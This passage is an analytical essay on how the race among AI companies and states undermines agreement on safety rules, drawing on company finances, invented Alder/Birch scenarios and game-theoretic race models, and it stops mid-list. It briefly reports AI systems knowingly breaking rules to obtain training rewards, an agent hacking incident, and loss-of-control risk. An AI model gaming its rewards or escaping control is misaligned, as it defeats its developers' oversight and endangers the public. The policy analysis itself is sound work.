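# How competition to be first in AI weakens agreement on regulating its risks

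## The claim and the competitors

Companies and governments are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) before their rivals do. Many of the people leading that competition also think the technology is dangerous, and in September 2026 the heads of several leading companies backed a call to slow it down, as Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). Yet at the start of that year, most of the measures companies took against the risks of AI were still voluntary, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). One explanation is that anyone who expects to gain a great deal by being first has a reason to resist any rule that would cause delay, even if they believe AI is dangerous.

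### Who is competing

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Universities have largely stopped building such models. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford HAI, counts 95 notable models from 2025. Companies produced 87 of them and universities produced one. Fifty came from the United States, 30 from China, five from South Korea and two from Europe. The research group Epoch AI picks the notable models by hand, for technical advance, historical importance or citations, so these counts are only a rough guide.

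The American developers that released the most models that year were OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, with 19; Google, with 12; Anthropic, which makes Claude, with seven; and Elon Musk's xAI, with five. Meta released three. In China, Alibaba released 11, DeepSeek four, and Moonshot AI and Z.ai three each. *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S.* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) names the same four Chinese companies as rapidly closing the American lead. Stanford HAI (2026) put that lead at only 2.7% in March 2026, when Anthropic had the top model. DeepSeek had briefly drawn level a year earlier.

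Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American "frontier champions" with a changing group of dozens of competitors in China. Gul notes that hardly anyone had heard of DeepSeek before it wiped $1 trillion off American technology shares in early 2025. A handful of chief executives in one country could meet to negotiate an agreement, but they could not make commitments for a competitor that nobody had yet noticed.

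Governments take part in different ways. The United States is home to most of the leading developers, and its president, Donald Trump, treats their success as a national contest. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In autumn 2026 he turned down calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). China has its own safety framework for AI, and 17 Chinese companies published safety pledges in December 2024 through an industry alliance.

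The European Union builds few leading models and competes mainly as a rule-maker, through its AI Act of 2024 and a voluntary code of practice that helps companies comply with the act. By the end of 2025, more than two dozen companies had signed the code. Bengio and colleagues list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the signatories, but not Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

### The harms and the rules

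Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes fraud, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help a novice make such a weapon. Malfunctions include invented facts, faulty code and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks come from wide use across society, such as job losses or weaker judgement in people who rely too much on AI.

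The dispute over speed and safety is mostly about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Loss of control is the most contested. Rendall and colleagues point to AI systems that knowingly broke rules to get the rewards used to train them, and to a 2026 hacking incident that involved OpenAI's agents and the company Hugging Face. They also report a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, while the majority thought it less likely than not.

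Proposed rules draw on five main tools, and a single law can combine several of them.

Most proposals start with testing before release. Testers give a model set tasks to measure its abilities, especially dangerous ones, and may add red-teaming, in which people try to get past the model's safeguards as an attacker would. In May 2026 the US government widened agreements that let it evaluate models before and after their public release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In August it reviewed a testing framework with several developers but did not publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Fortune, 2026). The government has also used compulsion. In June it placed two of Anthropic's models under export controls, which effectively took them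 off the market, and it let them return after working with the company on their security.

An outside audit goes further than a test because the auditor can examine the company as well as the model, for instance by checking whether staff follow the company's announced safety procedures. A September 2026 accord between the White House and leading technology companies includes independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, list the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and note that the commitments are voluntary.

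In incident reports, developers record and share cases in which building or using AI has caused harm, so that others can learn from the failures and regulators can see how often they occur. Two laws, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, already require developers to share some information about risks.

Liability gives a company that expects to compensate victims a reason to prevent harm, even if no official inspects it. Ordinary negligence and contract law already covers AI companies, but Bengio and colleagues are uncertain how well it fits. Harm is hard to trace to one design choice, and responsibility may lie with the developer, the company that built a product on the model, or the user. Insurance could turn liability into day-to-day supervision, since an insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has a reason to check its client's precautions. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*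 (2025) examines that idea and finds little sign that the major developers are too poor to pay court awards, a common worry about dangerous industries.

The most demanding proposals limit the speed of AI development itself. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a safety threshold represents the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions. The threshold rises at a steady rate, and the danger begins when the most capable AI rises above it. Pacing at the threshold means advancing exactly as fast as safety does. Some companies have written conditional limits on development into their own policies. Under the framework OpenAI had at the end of 2025, the company would halt further development if a model reached the "critical" level of danger, until its safeguards met a matching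 standard.

### The argument in five premises

The claim that competition weakens agreement on such rules has five premises:

1. Companies and states expect large gains from being first.
2. Safety rules cost time or money.
3. The gain is private, while much of the risk is shared.
4. Those who expect the gain have the means to influence policy.
5. Each government fears that a rival will not follow its rules.

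The conclusion is that people fail to agree on rules, or agree only on weaker ones, even when they accept that the risk is real. For example, lawmakers can keep a test but drop the penalty for failing it, exempt the largest companies, or let companies judge their own results.

The first premise concerns first-mover advantage, the extra gain that goes to whoever reaches a capability or a market before its rivals. For a company that gain is mainly commercial. For a state it could include a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one state or company dominate all the others. Some people expect an early lead to grow by itself through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. The premise is about expectations, so it applies even to a company that is wrong to expect a huge gain, because that company will resist delay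 as stubbornly as one that is right.

The cost in the second premise comes partly from paying testers and auditors, but more of it may come from delay. Bengio and colleagues describe a developer that holds back a model for more testing and risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor. If each company reduces its precautions because the others might, the result is a race to the bottom. Rendall and colleagues apply the phrase to regulation as well as to company practice.

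Economists have studied the third premise most closely. A company that releases a risky model early keeps the revenue, but people who never bought the product may suffer much of the harm. The extreme case is a shared hazard, a risk of disaster that falls on everyone, whichever competitor causes it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats the risk that a racing developer imposes on others and the pull of the prize as separate quantities. Competitors can also share a hazard with one another. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* warns that an "AI Three Mile Island", after the American nuclear accident of 1979, could devastate the whole sector.

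The fourth premise moves the argument from incentives to power, since wanting a weak rule doesn't change the law unless one can influence the people who write it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes one participant's comment that race dynamics contribute directly to "increased lobbying for deregulation". Influence can also produce more rules. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry, or some firms in it, shape rules for their own benefit, and critics of the 2026 call for a slower pace warned that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

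The fifth premise applies the same reasoning to states. A government may want its companies to take more care but hesitate to require it, because the delay would help a foreign rival that has no such rule. This problem resembles what international relations scholars call the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make its rivals less safe, so they respond in kind. A country that speeds up its AI work only to avoid falling behind may look to its rivals as if it is trying to dominate.

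The first three premises together explain why a competitor left to itself takes too much risk. If safety rules were no burden, a company could badly want to be first and still welcome them. If all the harm from a model fell on the company that made it, self-interest would lead the company to take many of the precautions a regulator would require. A common rule, meaning one limit that binds every competitor at once, could in principle solve this problem, because nobody loses their place if it slows everyone alike. The last two premises explain why a common rule is hard to get. Within a country, the companies it would bind can lobby against it, and between countries, no government can make its rival adopt it.

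*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes developers, firms and states that value safety but believe that going slower would put them at a disadvantage, so each behaves reasonably and all of them end up less safe. The paper adds that competition does not always reduce safety, and that researchers have to establish the effect in each setting. The argument is therefore that competition puts pressure on safety, and how strong that pressure is depends on facts about each premise.

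### Agreeing on the risk, the rule and its reach

"Agreement" about AI can mean that people accept that the risk is real, that they want the same rule, or that they have settled whom the rule binds and how to check compliance. An invented case shows how people can agree in one of these senses but not in another.

Two firms, Alder and Birch, are both training models that could help someone design a virus. Their chief executives sign a statement that such a model might start an epidemic, and both believe it. Alder, whose next model is half a year from release, proposes that an outside laboratory test every new model for three months. Birch, which plans to release in four weeks, proposes that each company test its own models and publish the results. They settle on six weeks of outside testing. Then Birch asks what they would do about a third developer, abroad, that has promised nothing, and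 Alder asks how it would find out if Birch used an untested model internally. Neither question has a good answer, so both firms release on their original schedules, even though both executives still believe such a model might start an epidemic.

Real developers also recognize similar risks without wanting the same rules. Bengio and colleagues compared the safety frameworks that 12 companies published or updated in 2025. Most cover similar dangers, chiefly weapons, cyberattacks and AI that acts on its own. They differ on how much danger should trigger a response, how often to test, and whether to respond by pausing work on a model or deleting it.

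A developer or a state has two options short of the common rule. One is unilateral restraint, which means accepting a limit whatever its competitors do. The other is a conditional commitment, a promise to accept a limit only if rivals verifiably accept it too. Unilateral restraint needs nobody else's consent, but it exposes the competitor that practises it to the loss described in the second premise. A conditional commitment avoids that loss but depends on verification.

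Verification is difficult now because outsiders see little of what developers do. Leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they sell. Stanford HAI found that developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025. For several of the largest, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, it found that developers no longer disclose the model's size, the amount of data or the length of training. A government or rival that wanted to check a promise about any of these would have to get the evidence another way.

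## What a company gains by being first

A company with the most capable model can charge more for it until a rival offers something as good. It may also keep the customers it wins, hire more easily, raise more money and use the model to build the next one. How much a company loses by stopping for a safety test depends on how long these advantages last.

### The months before rivals catch up

In June 2026, soon after Anthropic had withdrawn its Fable model under government pressure, OpenAI agreed to the Trump administration's request to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of business customers, as *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* recounts. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that such delays hurt developers commercially. He argues that they spend enormous sums on training and recover much of the money in the few months when a model is widely available and still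 among the best (quoted in Willison, 2026). Then competitors arrive and margins shrink, so "every week of delay is eating into the narrow window". He adds that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve only the hundred or so companies a government approves. Ball had a stake in this, because he had just started working on AI policy at OpenAI, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI* (2026).

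The best public test of his argument is *Can AI companies become profitable?* by Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) of Epoch AI. They estimated that from August to December 2025, while GPT-5 was its flagship, OpenAI took in about $6 billion and spent about $4 billion on the computing needed to run its models, which left a gross profit of about $2 billion. It had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's release. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months. The researchers compare a frontier model to "rapidly-depreciating infrastructure", whose owner has to extract its value before a competitor or a successor makes it obsolete.

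Ball is right that the window is short, but GPT-5 probably didn't recover its costs in that window, even without any delay by the government. The $5 billion is a rough figure, since research for one model also helps with later ones. OpenAI's gross profit of $2 billion over 18 weeks comes to about $110 million a week, but a week's delay would have cost it less than that, because the profit came from everything it sold and most subscribers would probably have kept paying for the older models a little longer.

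The newest models may not be the main source of high margins either. The research company FutureSearch predicted that developers' margins would stay above 50% through 2025. Average margins did, but only because developers sold more of their cheaper, older models and signed more deals with large businesses. Margins on frontier models fell below 50%.

Anthropic's results for 2026 are better. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, examines the prospectus that the company filed in October before selling shares to the public. Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue in early 2025, and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. That quarter it made an operating profit of $974 million, its first in the six quarters that the prospectus covers.

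Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has long argued that an AI company can lose money even when its individual models are profitable. Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* describes an example in which each model earns twice what it cost to train, but the company still reports a loss because it is paying for a much more expensive successor. The example depends on customers paying enough for each improvement before cheaper models catch up.

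### What a four-week delay costs

The two invented firms, Alder and Birch, can show how much a company's profit depends on whether it releases first or waits, using numbers that are also invented. Alder spends $3 billion training a model and releases it 26 weeks before Birch has anything as good. During that lead, the model earns $200 million a week after running costs. Once Birch catches up, it earns Alder $50 million a week for another 26 weeks, until the next generation replaces it. Alder takes in $6.5 billion over the year and keeps $3.5 billion after paying for the training.

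Suppose Alder alone holds the model back for four weeks of safety tests. Birch releases on its original date, and the next generation also arrives on time. Alder loses four of its most profitable weeks, worth $800 million. That is nearly a quarter of its profit, although the delay takes up less than a tenth of the model's commercial life.

If every developer waits four weeks, Birch is delayed equally, and Alder still has 26 weeks before a competitor matches it. If the next generation is also delayed by four weeks, Alder's only loss is that it receives its money a month later. At an interest rate of 10% a year, that delay costs it about $50 million.

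| | Weeks without an equal | Earnings before training costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody waits | 26 | $6.5 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Only Alder waits | 22 | $5.7 billion | $2.7 billion |
| Everyone waits | 26 | $6.5 billion, four weeks later | about $3.45 billion |

The same test costs Alder sixteen times as much when it waits alone as when its competitors wait too. Even if they do wait, a single company outside the agreement could cause most of that loss by releasing a model that matches Alder's on the original date.

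Real companies reason similarly about the larger step of halting development. Fortune reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training models while competitors continued. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's prospectus, concludes that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals did, but would slow development only if the whole industry slowed too.

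### Advantages that can outlast a release

A business that has built its software around one model must test and adjust it before switching to another. These switching costs could keep customers loyal after a rival catches up. Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a Chinese summary of the company's prospectus. More than 11,900 customers were spending over $100,000. This growth doesn't prove loyalty, though, because those customers may also have spent more on other companies' models.

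Customers can also leave easily. About 83% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from usage charges, and many of its contracts let customers cut back or cancel with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Anthropic has tried to keep large customers by offering lower prices to those who commit to a minimum spend over several years.

Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, after more than doubling in the second. Mowshowitz thinks the slowdown was partly due to disappointing Anthropic models, a strong model from OpenAI, and customers' worries about how Anthropic stores their data. A few months of weaker models would matter less if habit kept customers from switching. Arbel and Tokson (2026) add in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* that AI products have few network effects, meaning that they become little more useful when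 other people use them too. A programmer can change models without persuading anyone else to do so, unlike someone who wants to leave a social network that all their friends use.

A lead also helps with hiring, because AI companies pay their staff largely in shares. According to Sevilla and colleagues, OpenAI awarded $6 billion in stock in 2025, or about $1.5 million for each of the 4,000 people it employed at the end of the year. Shares are most attractive to recruits who expect them to rise. But researchers take their knowledge with them when they leave, and Arbel and Tokson list poaching as one way rivals catch up.

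Capital may matter more than either, since each new model tends to cost far more than the last. Sevilla and colleagues point out that even an unprofitable model can help a company raise money, because it demonstrates progress. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, and financing brought in $110.8 billion in the first half of that year. But investors can quickly lower their expectations. Anthropic's growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter, less than investors had expected of a company in the lead. Some of them then talked of valuing it at $1.5 trillion to $1.7 trillion instead of $2 trillion, according to Parekh.

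The remaining advantage comes from using AI to develop AI. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. By October Anthropic was telling investors that its models "increasingly perform our research" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Mowshowitz thinks recursive self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and reads the prospectus as warning that the company will lose to its rivals without it.

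If a lead grows in this way, the months a company spends using a model internally could be worth more than the months it spends selling the model without competition. The company would then have more reason to resist limits on training or internal use than tests before public release. The limits could slow the growth of its lead, while the tests would leave internal use alone.

Arbel and Tokson doubt that such a lead would last. They expect diminishing returns, as with most technologies, and think the supply of chips, factories and electricity will limit progress. They argue that unless self-improvement is exponential, competitors will catch up soon after their own systems begin to improve themselves. They wrote in May, before Anthropic disclosed how much of its code Claude was writing. Their argument could still hold, because AI could greatly speed up research at every company without keeping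 any of them ahead.

### Money already promised

In anticipation of these gains, American technology firms have committed more than $800 billion a year to AI capital spending for 2025 to 2027, according to Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. Much of that money pays for data centres where developers such as Anthropic rent computing power.

Anthropic has promised to buy at least $475 billion of computing from cloud companies, and chip leases bring its commitments to as much as $750 billion, according to Kahn. Parekh puts the total at about $800 billion. Anthropic owes much of this money whether or not its customers use the computers. If its revenue stayed at the third-quarter level of $16.8 billion a quarter, it would need about seven years of revenue to cover the $475 billion alone. In June, its customers were under contract to buy only about $10.8 billion of future services.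 "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly," the company told investors.

Such contracts make even a shared delay more expensive than the table suggests. If Alder and Birch both wait four weeks, neither loses customers to the other, but both must keep paying for their data centres while they wait longer for revenue from their new models. In the meantime, they can use the computers to serve older models or continue research.

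Anthropic also sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering in history, and its shares opened at $111.50 after an offer price of $83, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that they closed just above $97, on a day when American share indexes hit seven-month lows. The company was worth $1.3 trillion at the close, according to Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026). CBS News, which seems to count more shares, put the value above $2 trillion at the day's peak. Parekh expects OpenAI to follow in 2027.

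Months earlier, Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) had predicted that public investors would demand growing earnings and wider margins from both companies. At Anthropic, those investors have little formal power to enforce such demands. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Trustees with no financial interest in the company choose a majority of its board, and the founders hold 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. These arrangements would let Anthropic's leaders accept a costly delay against shareholders' wishes, but they would still face a lower share price, which would make it harder to raise money and less rewarding to work there.

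Roughly 40% of the stock market depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios, so news of a slowdown could hurt even investors who own no shares in any AI developer.

### How quickly a lead wears away

If leads are as brief as the evidence suggests, companies may be paying too much for them. Graylin reports that users of the American coding tool Cursor changed their favourite model almost every month in 2025. Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls at a median rate of 50-fold a year. In Dubach's comparison, one of Alibaba's Qwen models matched Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on some benchmarks at 10 cents per million input tokens (the fragments of text by which developers charge), against Anthropic's $3. A few selected benchmarks can make the cheaper model look better than it is, but a customer with a simple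 task may not need the stronger one.

Open-weight models speed up commoditisation, in which competing products become so alike that buyers choose mainly on price. Their developers publish the trained model, so other companies can run and modify it on their own computers without paying the developer for each use. Graylin describes a group of Chinese models from early 2026 that came within a few percent of the American leaders at about a tenth of the price. American companies use them too. Cursor presented a coding model as its own work but had built it on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In April, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many developers' models, were Chinese. OpenRouter's figures leave out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so they probably exaggerate the shift to Chinese models.

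Rivals can also copy a model that its developer keeps private. In distillation, a company trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Arbel and Tokson report that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Graylin doubts that copying explains most Chinese progress. He notes that researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers, and that American companies also distil one another's models.

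Sometimes a release helps competitors by proving that an idea works. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but competitors now knew that the approach was worth pursuing. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later.

Imitation of this kind makes a safety delay less expensive for the leader. If Birch can catch up only by studying or distilling Alder's finished model, it can't start until Alder releases it. A four-week delay by Alder therefore delays Birch too, and Alder loses about $50 million even though only Alder chose to wait. Alder loses the $800 million when Birch is building its model independently, as Google was when it overtook GPT-5. Leading developers face both kinds of competitor, so delay is still expensive for them.

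A shorter lead is worth less overall, but each week of it accounts for a larger share of the profit. If Birch catches up after 13 weeks instead of 26 and nothing else changes, Alder's profit falls from $3.5 billion to $1.55 billion. A four-week delay by Alder alone still costs it $800 million, now about half of its profit. Commoditisation can therefore make a developer less willing to delay, even though it reduces the profit from being first.

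Some leads do last. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the machines that make the most advanced chips, where leaders have stayed ahead for decades because their advantage lies in factories, capital and skills that are hard to write down. AI companies may hope for a similar advantage from their data centres and power supply, which rivals can't copy by distilling a model. Sevilla and colleagues also see ways for developers to stay profitable despite fast imitation. Companies could specialize, as Anthropic did with coding, or the market could settle into a few large sellers whose customers have little choice.

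### The gain companies expect

So far, companies have gained little compared with what their investors expect. At the $1.3 trillion close, Anthropic was worth more than 300 times its annualized second-quarter operating profit. Investors' rising valuation of the company also caused most of the $80.7 billion net loss it reported for the first half of 2026. About $72.4 billion of that loss came from a rise in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares, so it becomes more valuable as the company does. Accounting rules treat the increase as a loss to the company, even though no cash leaves it.

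Investors can be patient with companies they expect to dominate a market. Uber lost $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year in 2023, according to Sevilla and colleagues. The hoped-for profits from AI are much larger. Many senior people at AI companies expect their systems to outdo humans at nearly all economically valuable work, which could bring in trillions of dollars even at thin margins. Others expect far less. On the day of Anthropic's debut, CBS News quoted a comment attributing the volatile share price to "wildly different opinions" about future profits.

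The gain that companies expect from being first drives their position on a rule, because they have to take that position before they know what their lead will be worth. If a proposed limit on training lowers the share price, staff and investors who hold shares lose money that day, even if the expected profits would never have arrived. By the time a company learns what its lead is worth, it may have signed contracts that it can pay for only if its optimistic forecast comes true. A developer without such contracts could change its mind about the market and wait a month at little cost.

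For this reason, evidence that AI is becoming a commodity weakens the case for racing more than it weakens companies' resistance to delay. For companies to accept delay, their executives and the investors they depend on would have to believe the evidence. Graylin observes that AI companies and their investors, who argue most loudly that the first to build human-level AI gains a decisive advantage, also have strong commercial interests in lighter regulation.

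Expecting large profits can also give a company a reason to support a rule. A company that hopes to earn trillions over several decades has a lot to lose in a disaster, and Anthropic warned its investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". On Alder's numbers, a month of tests that applied to everyone would cost the company $50 million, which would be worth paying if the tests removed even a small risk of losing the whole business. Testing when its competitors did not would cost $800 million, which is much harder to justify to shareholders.

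## Why rivals take more risk than they would choose together

Alder counts what a safety test costs the company but leaves out the harm it might prevent, much of which would fall on Birch and the public. In most mathematical models of this problem, each competitor makes a sensible choice for itself, and all of them run a risk they would have rejected if they had decided together. The models differ on how large the extra risk is and whether competitors can avoid it without a law.

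### Cutting safety to stay ahead

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Only the winner's precautions affect the risk of disaster. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

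A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, or how much the team minds losing. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone else's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can still win by choosing a safety level just below s − D. Its AI would then work safely with a probability of almost s − D, so winning this way is worth about s − D. If it lets the leader win instead, it gets 1 − e with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e). Overtaking the leader therefore pays when

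s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader keeps its lead only if it chooses a safety level of D/e or less. If D is at least e, the leader can choose complete safety without losing its lead.

With a lead of D = 0.3 and e = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. To overtake, the runner-up would have to drop every precaution and make disaster certain. With the same lead and e = 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. The runner-up could win by choosing a level just below 0.3, but winning that way would be worth 0.3 to it, the same as losing (half of 0.6), so it has no reason to try.

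With e = 0.5, both teams would gain from an agreement to take full precautions. The leader's payoff would rise from 0.6 to 1, and the runner-up's from 0.3 to 0.5. But the runner-up could then break the agreement by cutting its safety to just under 0.7 and win the race, which would raise its payoff to almost 0.7. The leader can foresee this, so it cuts its own safety first.

Armstrong and colleagues also varied the number of teams and what the teams know. They drew each team's capability at random from a range. The table applies their formulas with e = 1 and capability from 0 to 2, so a team can gain up to twice as much from skill as from dropping all its precautions.

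| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams raise the risk because the best two are likely to be closer in ability. The average gap between them is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five, so the leader of a crowded race can keep less safety without losing its lead. Knowledge of where they stand also raises the risk, because teams can see when cutting safety will help them win. A team without that knowledge gains little from a small cut, since the cut probably won't change who wins, and it makes a disaster more likely if the team was going to win anyway. A team that knows a rival is just behind can work out exactly how much safety it has to give up to stay ahead.

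Both results have exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams makes the race safer, because only weak teams cut their precautions and a weak team rarely beats many others. When enmity is low and skill matters little, the race can be safer if teams know everyone's capability than if they know only their own.

### How people play the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a simple race of this kind. They recruited participants online, paired them and asked each to play a company developing a technology. Their main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. In every round, both players chose between Safe, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had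 a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

Choosing Unsafe put only the winner at risk of losing all their points. For a winner who had chosen it in every round, the chance of this was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner who had chosen it in half the rounds ran half that risk.

In the 90% group, a player can gain by taking a risk that the other avoids, even though both do worse if they always take it. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always choose Safe tie and get 59 points each. If one of them switches to Unsafe for one round, that player wins outright but runs a 10% risk of losing everything, and can expect about 99 points, while the opponent gets fewer than nine. If both always choose Unsafe, each can expect about seven.

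On average, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the group with a maximum risk of 10%, and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that people's taste for gambling would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. The difference between the 60% and 90% groups was negligible, at about 0.03 standard deviations. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, differed from each of the others by about a third of a standard deviation.

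Players responded more clearly to each other. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if their opponent had just chosen Unsafe (p = 0.002).

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step they trailed. That estimate is barely significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.048), and it is not significant when the analysis leaves out what players did in the first round (p = 0.113). But among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that those in front were more likely to choose it again. The researchers looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so a new experiment would have to confirm them.

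Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether competition made people less careful than they would have been alone. Each participant's risks also affected only that participant, so the experiment doesn't test how people treat a shared hazard. Its best evidence is for imitation, which turns one competitor's shortcut into a race to the bottom.

In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts had already studied when a regulator should intervene in such a race. They simulated developers who tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. When someone can win the race quickly, a rule that enforces precautions helps only if the risk of a setback is in a middle range, where everyone would be better off being careful but each developer still earns more by taking shortcuts. Developers take care without the rule when the risk is higher, and the rule does harm when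 the risk is lower, because the benefits of speed then outweigh the accidents. In a long race, developers can be more cautious than is good for society, so a regulator would do better to encourage some risk-taking.

### Moving too fast

A developer can increase the danger by moving faster, even if it drops no precautions. Suppose Alder and Birch both run every safety test that anyone has invented. If each company finishes a new generation of models every three months, but safety researchers need six months to understand one, the companies will soon be building systems that nobody knows how to test properly. An auditor who checked whether they had followed their procedures would find nothing wrong. A regulator can make a company restore tests it skipped, but if the problem is speed, a rule has to slow development to give researchers more time.

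When speed and safety draw on the same money and staff, spending more on one leaves less for the other. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. In their model, if more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more on speed and less on safety, and AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives.

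When more than a critical number of firms compete, they keep racing even though each expects achieving AGI to do the firm more harm than good. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris account of the research (2026) that a firm that drops out would still suffer any catastrophe its rivals caused, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." That could help explain how an executive can sincerely warn about AI and still spend billions of dollars developing it.

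*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, models how much faster competitors move than they would under a common rule. It has three equal developers and covers a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer puts a fixed five percent of its computing into safety research and decides how to divide the rest between making its AI more capable and serving customers.

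In the model, slowing down lets safety researchers learn more before each new level of capability arrives, which reduces the danger at every later level. But developers also spend longer at each level, and a dangerous system can cause a catastrophe in any month it exists. With the numbers Gan uses, the learning outweighs the added exposure, so delay makes a catastrophe less likely. Each extra month helps less as the remaining danger shrinks.

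Three forces determine whether a developer will accept another month of delay:

- **Discounting.** Money that arrives later is worth less. At 3% a year, waiting a month costs the developer 0.25% of the value it expects.
- **The contest for the prize.** The three developers start with equal chances of becoming the market leader. A developer that falls a month behind sees its chance drop from 33.3% to about 31.7%, which is a loss of 5%. The prize makes up half of the value at stake, so the delay costs another 2.5%.
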